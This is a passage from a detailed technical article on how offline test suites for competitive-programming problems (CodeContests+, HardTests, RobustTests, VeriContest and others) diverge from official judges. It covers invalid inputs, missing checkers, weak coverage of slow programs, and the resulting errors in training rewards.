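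Reporting a score as if it came from the official judge requires the level to be right, so the relevant figure is the difference between offline and official scores in percentage points. If the error rates are known for that model's programs, one can also solve the equation above for the official score:

official score = [offline score − (1 − TNR)] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For an offline score of 23.6%, this gives (0.236 − 0.05) / 0.93, or 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the rates used in it. With a TNR of 0.94 instead of 0.95, the result would be 19.1%.

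ByteDance claims a "strong correlation" while explaining its training rewards, and each official verdict applies to a single program, so a correlation across programs, such as phi, seems the more natural reading. But the team also used the phrase "offline evaluation set" and ran its evaluation problems in the same sandbox, which would fit a comparison of scores. If the claim is about scores, it could be true even of an evaluator that gives poor rewards.

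### A study that publishes its coefficients

Microsoft's developers of inline code suggestions, which appear in the editor as a programmer types, had a similar problem. They could score each new version of their model on offline benchmarks, but they wanted to know what programmers would do with its suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with programmers' behavior for 20 versions tested in controlled experiments on users. It gives Pearson and Spearman correlation coefficients for 18 pairs of offline and online measures, separately for two phases of development. Each coefficient is based on eight to ten experiments, except in one case where there was too little data to calculate one.

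One of the team's benchmarks yields a ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions. Versions with a higher ratio tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed by real users, with a Spearman correlation of −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. To estimate the uncertainty, the team resampled its experiments with replacement 5,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. The resulting 95% intervals run from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to +0.34 in the second. The second interval includes both a very close relationship and a weak one in the opposite direction. After the team adjusted for the number of pairs it had tested, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

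Publishing several pairs also revealed a possible flaw in one benchmark, a set of simulated editing sessions. In the first phase, a version's score on it correlated weakly with accepted suggestions (0.25) and much more strongly with dismissed ones (0.84). The developers think the score may partly reflect how many suggestions a version makes.

These coefficients can't be applied to contest graders, because the online measure is human behavior and each data point is a whole model version. They concern how versions rank and don't show whether any single suggestion was graded correctly. The developers state all this and report the number of experiments, so readers can see that the −0.71 is weak evidence. They treat the results as hypotheses for further testing and don't consider their offline ranking validated.

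## Valid inputs and correct checkers

A low TPR usually comes from a fault in the offline evaluator, not in the programs. Wang and colleagues traced the lowest rates in CodeContests, the older dataset they rebuilt as CodeContests+, to many test inputs that broke the constraints in the problem statement and to missing checkers for problems with several right answers.

### Inputs that break the constraints

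Suppose the course problem's test suite contains the earlier invalid input, in which two courses require each other. A solution that keeps a queue of courses whose prerequisites are done prints nothing, because neither course ever enters the queue. Another common solution recursively visits a course's unvisited prerequisites before listing the course. It starts at course 1, moves to course 2, finds course 1 already visited, and prints 2 1.

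The official judge accepts both programs. But if the developer's reference solution uses a queue, the stored output is empty and the evaluator rejects the recursive program. If the reference solution is recursive, the evaluator rejects the queue program. A proper checker would reject both programs because no valid order exists.

Wang and colleagues write that invalid inputs can also cause false acceptances. Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a test never makes a failing program pass, so this can happen only indirectly, as when an invalid input takes the place of a valid one that would have exposed a mistake.

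Many of the invalid inputs in CodeContests came from mutation, the random alteration of existing inputs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, the paper on DeepMind's system for writing contest programs. They flipped bits, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters. To check each mutated input, they ran 30 correct solutions on it and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output.

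CodeContests still contains invalid inputs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of taking many attempts from one model, reports that for 35 of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, solutions labeled correct failed the dataset's own tests. Some mutated inputs contained a zero where the problem statement promised a positive integer. Wang and colleagues later ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed.

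Thirty solutions can easily agree on the output for an invalid input. For example, any program that reserves a little spare memory can handle 200,001 courses, one over the limit, but a correct program with room for exactly 200,000 may crash. Some of the invalid third of inputs are therefore probably harmless to most programs. The 67.1% figure also depends on validators written by a language model, which can be too strict or too lenient.

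Invalid inputs also occur outside CodeContests. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI-written programs run, took its tests from a published set for LeetCode, a site for practicing interview problems. Its developers had to remove inputs that were malformed or outside the stated bounds, which left 9,188 tests for 99 problems.

### Comparing outputs

Li and colleagues used the outputs of correct human solutions to find problems where a plain text comparison would reject valid alternative answers. They assumed a problem had several right answers if, on the same test, the solutions printed at least five different outputs or several solutions agreed on each of two different outputs. About a quarter of the problems in their validation set met this criterion.

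The team still compared each program's output with a single answer, the one most human solutions had printed, and acknowledged that this could underestimate the model. Accepting any output that a human solution had printed reduced false rejections but significantly increased false acceptances. It would also miss some right answers to problems that have millions of them, such as the course problem.

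To allow for differences in formatting and rounding, Li and colleagues ignored case and spacing and treated decimals as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001. One tolerance doesn't suit every problem, though. If a problem requires nine correct decimal places, a program that is wrong in the sixth would pass the offline check but be rejected by the official judge.

Some developers avoid the need for custom checkers, also called "special judges", by leaving out the problems that require them. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), a benchmark of test writing, excludes all such problems. Excluding them from training would remove about a quarter of the problems, including most of those that ask for any valid construction.

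Another shortcut is to ignore the order of the output, as *PerfArena* does where alternative orderings are legitimate. In the course problem, the evaluator would then accept the invalid order 4 3 2 1, because every arrangement of the four courses contains the same four numbers.

### How CodeContests+ builds its tests

Wang and colleagues began with the 13,610 problems in CodeContests and removed those they couldn't use, such as interactive problems and those with no correct submission or no stated input ranges. For each of the remaining 11,690, one agent wrote a generator, one a validator and one a checker. Each agent is a language model that writes a program and revises it in response to error messages.

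The generator agent reads the statement, summarizes the constraints and considers what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes the generator and about 20 commands for running it. In one example, a garden is divided into squares with flowers on each, and a solution must connect up to seven important squares with concrete while killing as few flowers as possible. The generator takes the garden's height and width, the number of important squares and a pattern. One pattern puts the important squares in the corners, and another puts 1,000 flowers on every square. The commands produce gardens ranging from one with a single square to several with 200, the most the problem allows.

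The agent must use a version of testlib, the library for problem setters, that ByteDance adapted for language models. It must take random numbers from testlib, not C++'s standard library, so that a command gives the same test on every platform. The seed, the number that starts a random sequence, comes from a hash of the command, and the agent may not change it. To get a new test of the same kind, the team adds a meaningless label to the end of the command, which changes only the seed. Running each command one to five times in this way produces the five versions of the dataset, 1x to 5x, with an average of 25 to 98 tests per problem.

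Meanwhile, the validator agent reads the same statement, lists the constraints on ranges, format and structure, and writes a program to check them. When this program rejects an input, it reports the broken constraint and, if possible, the line. The generator agent uses the report to revise its generator and commands, and the cycle repeats until every input passes. In the course problem, the program might report that courses 17 and 42 require each other. The generator agent could then switch to the generator described earlier, which picks prerequisites according to a hidden order.

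The validator can be wrong too, so Wang and colleagues run it on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which should be valid. If the validator rejects a sample, crashes or doesn't compile, the validator agent has to fix it. This catches many validators that are too strict, but not those that omit a constraint, because a valid sample passes whether or not the validator checks that constraint. The team has no automatic way to detect such omissions and acknowledges that a small number of invalid inputs remain.

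### A validator with gaps

The example validator that Wang and colleagues print has gaps of this kind. It belongs to "Color the Map Extreme", a problem where countries are polygons and the task is to find the fewest colors a map needs if countries that share a stretch of border must have different colors. The problem statement limits each input to 35 maps, but the validator never counts them.

The problem statement also guarantees that no two countries overlap. The validator checks for a corner of one country strictly inside another and for borders that cross. Two identical countries have neither, so the validator accepts them even though they overlap.

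Correct programs could disagree about such an input. The problem lists every country's corners counterclockwise, so on a valid map two neighbors trace their shared border in opposite directions. A program that relies on this would find no shared border between identical countries and answer one color, while a program that ignores direction would answer two. The official judge could accept both programs, but the offline evaluator would reject one.

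Zhou and colleagues try to catch missing constraint checks by testing the validators. A language model writes 40 inputs for each problem, of which 10 are valid and 30 break a constraint by a small margin. The model also writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. If one of the 30 invalid inputs contains a forbidden cycle, a validator that doesn't check for cycles will misclassify it. But because the same model writes the inputs and the validators, both may omit the same constraint.

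This selection step has a small measured benefit. Without it, the system wrongly rejected 1.3% of correct programs instead of 1.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the 1.2% figure. Shi and colleagues also have a model attack its own validators and checkers, but they need human experts for some constraints, such as a guarantee that a graph has a Hamiltonian path (a route that visits every point exactly once).

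Professional problem setters make such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues cite an incorrect test in Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

### How CodeContests+ builds its checkers

The checker agent first decides whether a problem has several correct answers, often from a phrase in the statement such as "output any". If so, it writes a checker for that problem. Otherwise, it picks from a set of ready-made checkers, including one for integers, one for case-insensitive yes-or-no answers, and three for decimals with tolerances of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

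The checker for the garden problem reads the contestant's plan and adds up the flowers the plan would kill. It compares this total with the one the contestant printed and with the jury's minimum. Then it checks that the concrete covers every important square and connects them all.

The order of these steps causes a minor error. Suppose a program prints a total of 0 and a plan with no concrete. The printed total matches the plan's, and 0 is lower than the jury's minimum, so the checker returns "fail", the verdict for a contestant who has beaten the jury. It never reaches the step that would show the plan connects nothing. This is harmless if the evaluator treats "fail" as a rejection, but a developer who uses that verdict to find faulty reference solutions would get a false alarm.

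The team tests a checker by giving it the sample output from the problem statement as both the contestant's output and the reference answer. To pass, the checker must accept the output. Even a plain text comparison would pass, because the two outputs are identical. The test therefore can't detect a checker that accepts only the reference answer, although Wang and colleagues report that checkers more often err by rejecting correct answers.

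Zhou and colleagues use a harder test, with 40 outputs per problem that look reasonable but may contain mistakes. Each output is labeled with the verdict it should get. *Solvita* (2026), a system of agents for solving contest problems, includes an instruction to write checkers that verify an output without comparing it with a reference. That should help in the course problem, where a checker can confirm an order using only the input. Checking without a reference is harder when a problem asks for the best answer, because the checker would have to find the optimum itself.

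### What the audit found

To evaluate the new tests, Wang and colleagues ran them on old submissions with known official verdicts. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs for each problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least 10 of each. This left 1.72 million submissions, each run on about 200 tests, for a total of more than 300 million program runs.

In CodeContests, the tests for over 4,000 problems, about two fifths of the total, had a TPR of at most 0.1 and a TNR of at least 0.9, so they rejected at least 90% of correct programs. The team attributes this to invalid inputs and missing checkers but doesn't say how many problems each affected. If a quarter of all the problems have several right answers, missing checkers could affect only about 2,500 problems, so they can't explain all 4,000.

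The high TNR on these problems doesn't show that their tests are good, since an evaluator that rejects every program has a TNR of 1. Suppose a problem has 100 correct and 100 wrong programs, and its valid tests pass every correct program but catch only 60 of the wrong ones. Adding an invalid input that makes 95% of all programs fail, whether they are correct or wrong, leaves only 5 correct programs passing, along with 2 of the 40 wrong programs that the valid tests missed. The TPR falls from 1 to 0.05, while the TNR rises from 0.60 to 0.98. Removing the invalid input later would sharply lower the TNR, even though it would improve the evaluator.

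For this reason, the team counted a problem as usable only if both rates were above a threshold. The 5x version of CodeContests+ had nearly twice as many usable problems as CodeContests, with about the same number of tests per problem. Even the 1x version, with a quarter as many tests, had over 80% more usable problems than CodeContests. Valid inputs and proper checkers evidently mattered more than the number of tests. For training, the team kept the problems with both rates at least 0.9, and these gave somewhat better results than CodeContests.

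Zhou and colleagues tested CodeContests+ and CodeContests on 195,988 human submissions for 7,538 problems. CodeContests+ wrongly rejected 31.6% of the correct programs, compared with 46.3% for CodeContests. This supports the direction of the audit's result, although the error rate of the rebuilt tests was still high. CodeContests+ accepted slightly more of the wrong programs, 8.6% compared with 7.7%, but CodeContests may have done better on this measure partly because some of its tests reject nearly everything. An independent comparison would be useful because Zhou and colleagues were presenting a rival system, which did better than both.

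Wang and colleagues report that 100% of their own tests are valid, but this is weaker evidence than the audit. They released only inputs that passed their validators, so the figure would be 100% no matter how many constraints the validators missed.

### Where the expected outputs come from

A valid input still causes wrong verdicts if its stored output is wrong, and a reference solution can be wrong on inputs that the official tests don't cover. If the reference solution were the accepted program that prints 2 instead of 3, the evaluator would reject every program that correctly prints 3.

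Running several reference solutions reduces this risk. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes an early recipe for doing so:

1. Leave out problems that need a special judge.
2. Give the model the problem statement and the instructions for CYaRon, a library for generating test data, and have it write a generator.
3. Produce 50 tests and run 10 correct submissions on them.
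4. Keep a test if at least 7 of the 10 submissions give the same output.
5. Keep the problem if at least 9 of the 10 pass all the remaining tests.

Of 1,000 contest problems, about 614 needed no special judge. The generator produced at least 40 valid tests for 463 of these, and the training set included 323 problems.

Agreement among most of the sampled programs does not show that an input is valid. Suppose the course problem asked only for the smallest number of terms needed to finish every course, which has one right answer. On the invalid input with two courses that require each other, a queue solution might print 0 and a recursive one 2. If six of the ten submissions use a queue, the recipe drops the test. If eight do, it keeps the test but then drops the problem, because two submissions fail. If nine do, it keeps both, and training penalizes every recursive solution that prints 2.

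The last step of the recipe effectively measures the TPR with only ten programs. If a test suite rejects one in five correct programs at random, there is a 38% chance that at least nine of ten will pass. The recipe also doesn't require any wrong program to fail, so it provides no information about the TNR.

He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accept the outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Comparing two solutions is less likely than comparing ten to reveal that correct programs disagree. For the 25.4% of problems where a text comparison isn't enough, a language model writes a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent.

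Newly invented problems have no accepted solutions. For these, *rStar-Coder* (2025) describes having a language model write several solutions, which the developers run on at least 50 inputs. If a majority of the solutions print identical outputs on every input, the developers treat those outputs as correct. The argument is that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. This is plausible for careless mistakes, but less so when the problem statement is easy to misread, because solutions from one model may all contain the same misreading, making the majority wrong.

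### Proving that inputs are valid

A validator checks inputs one at a time. In *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) instead prove that a generator can't produce an invalid input. Each problem has a precondition, which formally defines a valid input, and a postcondition, which defines a correct output. A language model writes the generator in Rust, along with a proof that every input the generator can produce satisfies the precondition. A tool called Verus then checks the proof.

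In the course problem, such a proof could rely on the hidden order, because a chain of prerequisites that always leads to earlier courses can never return to its starting course. When a constraint guarantees that the input contains a certain structure, the generator builds that structure first. For example, it could create a Hamiltonian path and then add other edges to the graph. A validator given only the finished graph might have to search for the path.

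The proof doesn't show that the precondition matches the problem statement. If the precondition omits the ban on cycles, Verus will accept a generator that creates them. This is the same overlooked constraint as before, and Xie and colleagues also rely on people to find it. Two experts reviewed each precondition and agreed on 993 of the 1,006. The review led to 14 corrections, including corrections to all 13 disputed preconditions.

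Postconditions, which serve as checkers, had more errors. The team converted 854 of them into programs, ran these on incorrect outputs, and found that 60 were too lenient. Manual review of the other 152 found 13 more. In a problem about finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, the postcondition accepted −9 and −8. Including 45 errors that reviewers had caught earlier, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correction.

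The method also covers only some problems because Verus supports a limited part of Rust. The team excluded problems that need decimals or complex data structures. The benchmark includes 722 of 3,106 LeetCode candidates. The expected outputs still come from running a solution that the official judge accepted, but that solution also has a proof that it satisfies the postcondition.

A proof of validity also does not show that the inputs are useful. For the course problem, a generator that always produces a single course with no prerequisites satisfies the precondition, so Verus would accept it, but almost any wrong program would pass the resulting tests.

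## Tests that catch wrong and slow programs

A test suite can accept a wrong program, called a false acceptance, even if all its inputs are valid and all its expected outputs are right. To reject the program, the suite needs at least one input that makes the program give a wrong output or exceed the time limit. Coverage is the extent to which a suite has such inputs for the mistakes that programs actually contain.

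### Early measurements

Li and colleagues measured these gaps in 2022 while building CodeContests. They had a one-billion-parameter model attempt problems from three datasets. From each dataset, they picked 50 problems the model had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem. Some programs were wrong, and others gave right answers but were too slow for the time limit.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
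|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 7.8 | 30% | No time limits for most problems |
| APPS (programming problems) | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The CodeContests team made two changes that reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. It added mutated test inputs, using up to ten hours of processor time per problem. It also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five tests, and those whose tests all had the same answer, which a program could pass by, for example, always printing "YES". Another 42% of accepted programs were correct but too slow. He et al. later cited the combined 46% as the share of slow programs, although it includes the 4% that were wrong.

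These figures are rough. Four percent of 50 is two programs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The labels also come from people reading code, not from an official judge. DeepMind (2022) published the labels for APPS and HumanEval, so others can check those.

The percentages are shares of accepted programs, so they depend on how often the model wrote a correct program and how many attempts it made. It made a million attempts per problem on CodeContests, 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. More attempts give a wrong program more chances to pass the tests, so the 4% on CodeContests is a better result than it looks.

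Mutation probably missed so many slow programs because it rarely makes an input much bigger. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so many of the inputs the team could mutate were short. Changing an integer slightly or swapping two characters leaves them short. In the course problem, a mutated version of the four-course input might have different prerequisites but would still have about four courses.

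### A method that only a chain slows down

Large inputs aren't always enough to expose a slow program. He and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the sum of the distances from all the nodes of a tree to its root, where every edge has a length. A naive program starts at each node in turn and walks up to the root, adding the edge lengths on the way.

Suppose the tree has 100,000 nodes, and a generator builds it by attaching each new node to a random earlier one. The average node is only about 11 steps from the root, so the program takes about 1.1 million steps and finishes almost instantly. If the tree is a single chain, the average node is about 50,000 steps away, and the program takes 5 billion steps. A good program gets each node's distance by adding one edge to its parent's distance, which takes about 100,000 steps on either tree.

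The random generator will almost never produce a chain, so someone has to think of that case and write a generator for it.

The same thing happened with a program that a language model wrote for an AtCoder problem. The problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes up. The program tries every starting square and walks until the next square is higher. With random heights, most walks end after a step or two, so the program passed the large random tests. It timed out on 100,000 heights in descending order, where every walk continues to the end of the row.

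### Five ways to make an input

HardTests, the dataset that He and colleagues built with their method, uses four kinds of input, none of which comes from mutation. One of its problems gives two numbers, n and m, of up to 500 million each. The program has to print the smallest number of multiplications by 2 or 3 that turns n into m, or −1 if it can't be done. For example, turning 120 into 51,840 takes seven multiplications.

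Mutation would slightly change an existing input such as this one. Changing 51,840 to 51,841 makes the answer −1, as do most other small changes.

In **direct writing**, a language model writes the inputs itself. HardTests asks for ten per problem, each at most 300 characters long. For this problem, the model wrote pairs such as 42 and 42, 48 and 72, and 7 and 21. Short inputs like these can test a program's logic but seldom its speed.

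The model writes a **random generator**, a program that draws random values within the stated limits. HardTests runs it 20 times. For this problem, almost every random pair has the answer −1, so a program that always prints −1 would probably pass these tests.

**Stratified generators** address this by producing inputs for each kind of answer. For one problem, the model wrote a function that multiplies n by 2 or 3 up to 20 times to get m, and another that picks an m that isn't a multiple of n. When a problem has several kinds of answer, HardTests uses these functions instead of the random generator and runs each one ten times.

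To create **aimed inputs**, the model describes several hypothetical flawed programs, works out where each would fail, and writes a generator for each of those situations. Here it described a program that tries every sequence of multiplications, and paired an n between 1 and 5 with an m of at least 400 million to make that program slow.

The imagined program would make about ten million calls, which a C++ program can probably finish in well under a second. But the inputs would catch a different mistake. A program might check that m is a multiple of n, count the factors of 2 and 3 in m/n, and print the count without checking whether any other factor remains. For n = 1 and m = 5, it would print 0 instead of −1. The stratified functions never expose this mistake, because m is never a multiple of n in their impossible cases. The ten inputs that the model wrote directly also miss it. When n is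 between 1 and 5, however, m is a multiple of n nearly half the time, and m/n almost always has a prime factor other than 2 or 3, so ten such inputs would almost certainly expose the mistake.

He and colleagues tried the method on 32,500 problems and got usable tests for 26,600. The most common reason for failure, affecting 6.6% of the problems, was that all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

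### Agreement with official verdicts

He and colleagues compared their tests with those in CodeContests and in TACO, another public dataset of programming problems. Three models each wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model from Alibaba, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

For the 653 AtCoder problems, the team ran the programs on official tests that AtCoder had once made public. CodeContests has few AtCoder problems, so the team made tests for them by following CodeContests' published mutation method. The other 600 problems came from Codeforces, where the team submitted programs by hand. It submitted half of the programs on which the three test suites disagreed, but only 5% of those on which they agreed. This saves submissions, but each agreed case must then count ten times as much for the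 average to be fair. The paper doesn't explain how it weighted them, so the AtCoder results are more reliable.

The team also used human submissions that already had official verdicts, covering 800 Codeforces problems. Each cell below gives precision, then recall (TPR), in percent. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese judging site.

| Programs and difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
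|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, level 1 | 96.4 / 79.5 | 92.6 / 92.7 | 95.2 / 98.0 |
| Qwen 7B, level 2 | 76.0 / 80.9 | 63.9 / 85.7 | 95.0 / 98.3 |
| Qwen 7B, level 3 | 53.8 / 65.5 | 39.3 / 65.6 | 70.8 / 75.4 |
| Qwen 7B, level 4 and above | 17.8 / 90.0 | 10.8 / 100 | 55.9 / 95.0 |
| Qwen 14B, level 4 and above | 34.1 / 84.5 | 24.1 / 98.6 | 59.7 / 93.9 |
| GPT-4o, level 4 and above | 63.3 / 74.8 | 57.7 / 91.6 | 82.4 / 96.4 |
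| Human, level 4 and above | 62.2 / 73.8 | 56.8 / 79.9 | 64.2 / 89.4 |
| Human, average of all levels | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

On the hardest problems, 17.8% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed HardTests. The odds formula given earlier implies that TACO's tests accepted about five and a half times as many of the wrong programs as HardTests did. Even so, 44% of the programs that HardTests accepted were wrong.

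These percentages seem to be based on very few correct programs, because the 7B model rarely solved a hard problem. The AtCoder percentages are consistent with a total of just 15 correct programs. If that is the total, HardTests accepted 14 of them along with 10 wrong programs, and TACO accepted 13 along with 37 wrong ones. The difference in wrong programs is too large to be due to chance, but a few more correct programs could easily change the exact precision.

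For human programs, TACO's average precision is slightly higher than that of HardTests. On level 2, TACO's precision is 91.5% and that of HardTests is 85.2%, and HardTests accepted about twice as many of the wrong programs. He and colleagues point out that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs exceed the time limit, compared with only 14.9% of the human ones, so large inputs catch fewer human mistakes. TACO's tests also reject nearly a fifth of the correct human programs. In one case, they rejected a correct division because it printed more decimal places than the stored answer. Faults like this make the tests reject wrong programs too, which raises precision without improving coverage.

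### Which inputs made the difference

The team also graded the programs with subsets of the inputs. With only the directly written inputs, precision for the 7B model on the hardest problems was 8.0%, lower than with either older dataset. Adding the random or stratified inputs raised it to 47.7%, and then adding the aimed inputs raised it to 55.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary large inputs.

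Aimed inputs mattered most on level 2, where they raised precision from 53.2% to 95.0%. All of that gain came from Codeforces, where precision rose from 40.7% to 93.3%, while on AtCoder it was already 97.6% and didn't improve. For GPT-4o's programs, the average gain from aimed inputs was only two points. He et al. call these inputs "the missing piece", but that description fits some groups of problems much better than others. Adding them lowered average recall by less than a point for every source of programs.

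Precision and recall also depend on which model writes the tests. On 500 AtCoder problems, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet raised precision on level 4 from 84.2% to 93.2% and lowered recall from 98.0% to 96.9%.

He and colleagues also tried to make tests for problems without any known solution. A language model wrote a brute-force program, which is slow but easy to get right, to compute the answers to ten small inputs. To test speed, the team added one input of the maximum size. The brute-force program can't solve it, so the evaluator ignores the answer and only checks that the program being tested finishes in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for a method in which a model writes both inputs and outputs.

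### Starting from wrong programs

HardTests relies on a model's description of what might go wrong. Other developers have a model write incorrect programs and use those programs to choose or create tests.

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues use wrong solutions to shrink a test suite. A model first writes a validator and a generator for ordinary, edge and complex cases, which yields about 107 tests per problem. Models of different sizes then write wrong solutions, standing in for programmers of different skill. For example, a beginner might write a quadratic-time program for a problem that an expert solves in linear time. The system then selects about 20 tests: those that expose these programs, the longest inputs to check speed, the shortest to check edge cases, and random tests to fill the remaining places.

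When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the full suites caught 95.6% of the wrong programs and the reduced suites caught 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the lowest-scoring model compared, the full suites caught 87.3%, less than the original tests. The team made these wrong programs the same way as the ones it used to choose the tests, which gave the reduced suites an advantage. The team also didn't use official verdicts or report how many correct programs the suites reject.

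The example generator in *Themis* produces many inputs with the same answer, a weakness that stratified inputs fix. In its problem, a girl must collect at least k candies from up to 50 boxes, each holding up to 50, and each box she chooses must hold more candies than the last. She can collect at most 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 candies. The function for ordinary cases draws k at random from 1 to 2,000, so k is out of reach and the answer is −1 for at least 36% of its inputs, and probably for many more.

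*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses wrong programs to write new tests as well as to select them. Its system, RobustTests, starts from the tests in CodeContests+. One example is an AtCoder problem where the task is to find the length of every edge in a tree, given the tree's shape and each node's total distance to all the other nodes.

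1. A model writes faulty programs. The system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, and only one from each group that passes and fails exactly the same tests. This leaves 12.
2. The model sees the faulty programs and writes 75 tests meant to break them. With the 177 existing tests, this makes 252.
3. A validator rejects two inputs. The system recomputes the outputs with a reference solution and drops two tests that break none of the faulty programs, leaving 248.
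4. The system groups the tests by which faulty programs they break and takes tests from each group in turn until it has 40.

The last step avoids using the budget on tests that all catch the same mistake. The first step, however, discards faulty programs that pass every existing test, because they look correct. These are the programs that the old suite falsely accepts. Every program that the system keeps already fails at least one old test. The new tests may still catch other mistakes, but the procedure doesn't target the ones that the old suite misses.

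Validity is again a problem with the new tests. The validators rejected about 30% of them, and when the team inspected the rest by hand, about 10% were still invalid. One test that the paper prints as example output is invalid. It describes a chain of six nodes in which the distances from the first node sum to 15 and those from the second sum to 12. The first edge is part of all five distances from the first node but only one from the second, so the difference of 3 must be four times the edge's length. That makes the length 0.75, but the problem guarantees whole numbers.

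As evidence for RobustTests, the team reports that models trained with it scored higher than models trained with other suites of about 40 tests. The team doesn't report how often RobustTests agrees with official verdicts.

### Training a model to write tests

A policy's mistakes change during training, so tests written for its earlier programs may miss later mistakes. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model both to solve problems and to write tests against its own recent programs, a method they call Test Cases Scaling.

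For each test, the model writes an input and the expected output. In the first stage, the model earns a reward if a reference solution prints that output and the test isn't copied from the problem statement. A trivial test can earn this reward. In the second stage, a particular wrong program that the model wrote recently must also fail the test. Small models almost never write such tests at the start, so the team switches to the second stage only when about 75% of the tests have correct outputs.

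The rewards for the model's solutions still come from the dataset's tests, and the new tests help choose among finished programs. The model writes several programs for a problem and one test per program, runs every program on all the tests, and submits the program that passes the most. A wrong expected output does less harm here than in an all-or-nothing reward, because every correct program usually loses the same single point.

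Xu and colleagues derive a limit on how often this choice goes wrong. Suppose there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests with valid inputs. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. Let δ be the share of tests that have a correct output and break a given wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to break. If δ is larger than α, then

probability of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × exp[−K(δ − α)² / 2]

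The exponent is proportional to the number of tests and to the square of the margin δ − α, so doubling the margin has the same effect as quadrupling the number of tests. With 16 programs, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% takes 127 tests at a margin of 0.3 and 32 tests at a margin of 0.6. If δ is no larger than α, the formula gives no guarantee, however many tests there are.

On TACO, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of the problems with a single program. Choosing among 16 programs raised this to 35.4% with one test per program, and only to 36.4% with four. When the tests came from CodeRM-8B, a separate model trained to write them, the result was 23.7%, slightly worse than submitting a single program.

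### What the number of tests leaves out

The average number of tests per problem, which developers often use to describe a test suite, can be misleading. The version of TACO that Ye and colleagues used averages 63.5 tests per problem, but nearly 40% of its problems have five or fewer, and 3,322 of roughly 12,300 have only one. Li and colleagues had already warned that an average can hide problems with few tests, and that many tests may check similar cases. Their own dataset had over 200 tests per problem and still let many slow programs through, while HardTests averages 39.

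He et al. measured redundancy by removing tests at random. Removing 60% of the official tests for 500 AtCoder problems lowered precision by only 0.63%, while removing the same share from HardTests lowered it by 5.94%. The official suites evidently contain many tests that catch the same programs, so another suite of the same size wouldn't necessarily match their coverage.

Each extra test also takes time to run. The HardTests evaluator stops at a program's first failure, so correct programs run the most tests. Checking one program still takes an average of 5.1 seconds on one processor. At that rate, the 512 programs in one step of the training run described earlier would take about 44 minutes on one processor, or 26 seconds on 100. He and colleagues consider this negligible compared with the rest of training, but Ye and colleagues found that their full test suites took too much compute and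 cut them to a fifth of their size.

Each extra test also increases the risk of rejecting a correct program. If each test independently has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that rejects a correct program, the chance that a suite has at least one such test is 18% with 40 tests and 63% with 200.

Software engineers often use another measure, line coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It doesn't measure speed. For example, a test with a three-node tree runs every line of the naive distance program without slowing it down. Ye and colleagues tried selecting tests by code coverage and found it ineffective for contest problems.

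He and colleagues compared HardTests with SymPrompt, which guides a model toward inputs that run as many paths through a program as possible. SymPrompt's tests ran 82% of the lines, but only 62% of the GPT-4o programs they accepted were correct. HardTests' tests ran 93% of the lines, and 96% of the programs they accepted were correct. Of the 163 programs, 36 were too slow. HardTests caught all 36, while SymPrompt's tests caused no timeouts in the brute-force programs.

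The Codeforces problem "Fools and Roads" allows trees of up to 100,000 nodes and up to 100,000 queries. SymPrompt's largest test had eight nodes and three queries, and its tests accepted one correct program and three that were too slow. HardTests used inputs close to the limits and rejected all three slow programs, but it also rejected the correct one for taking too long. The HardTests paper suggests using slightly smaller inputs, or processors more like those of the official judge.

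## How the sandbox changes verdicts

A program that runs close to the time or memory limit may pass on one machine and fail on another, even with the same tests. TimDee, a Codeforces user, reported solutions to two old IOI problems that pass on the judging site oj.uz but fail on Codeforces, despite expecting oj.uz to have slower machines. A commenter noticed that the time limits also differed, from three seconds on Codeforces to four to five on oj.uz. The developer of an offline evaluator has to choose both the machines and the limits.

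### A 10% slowdown

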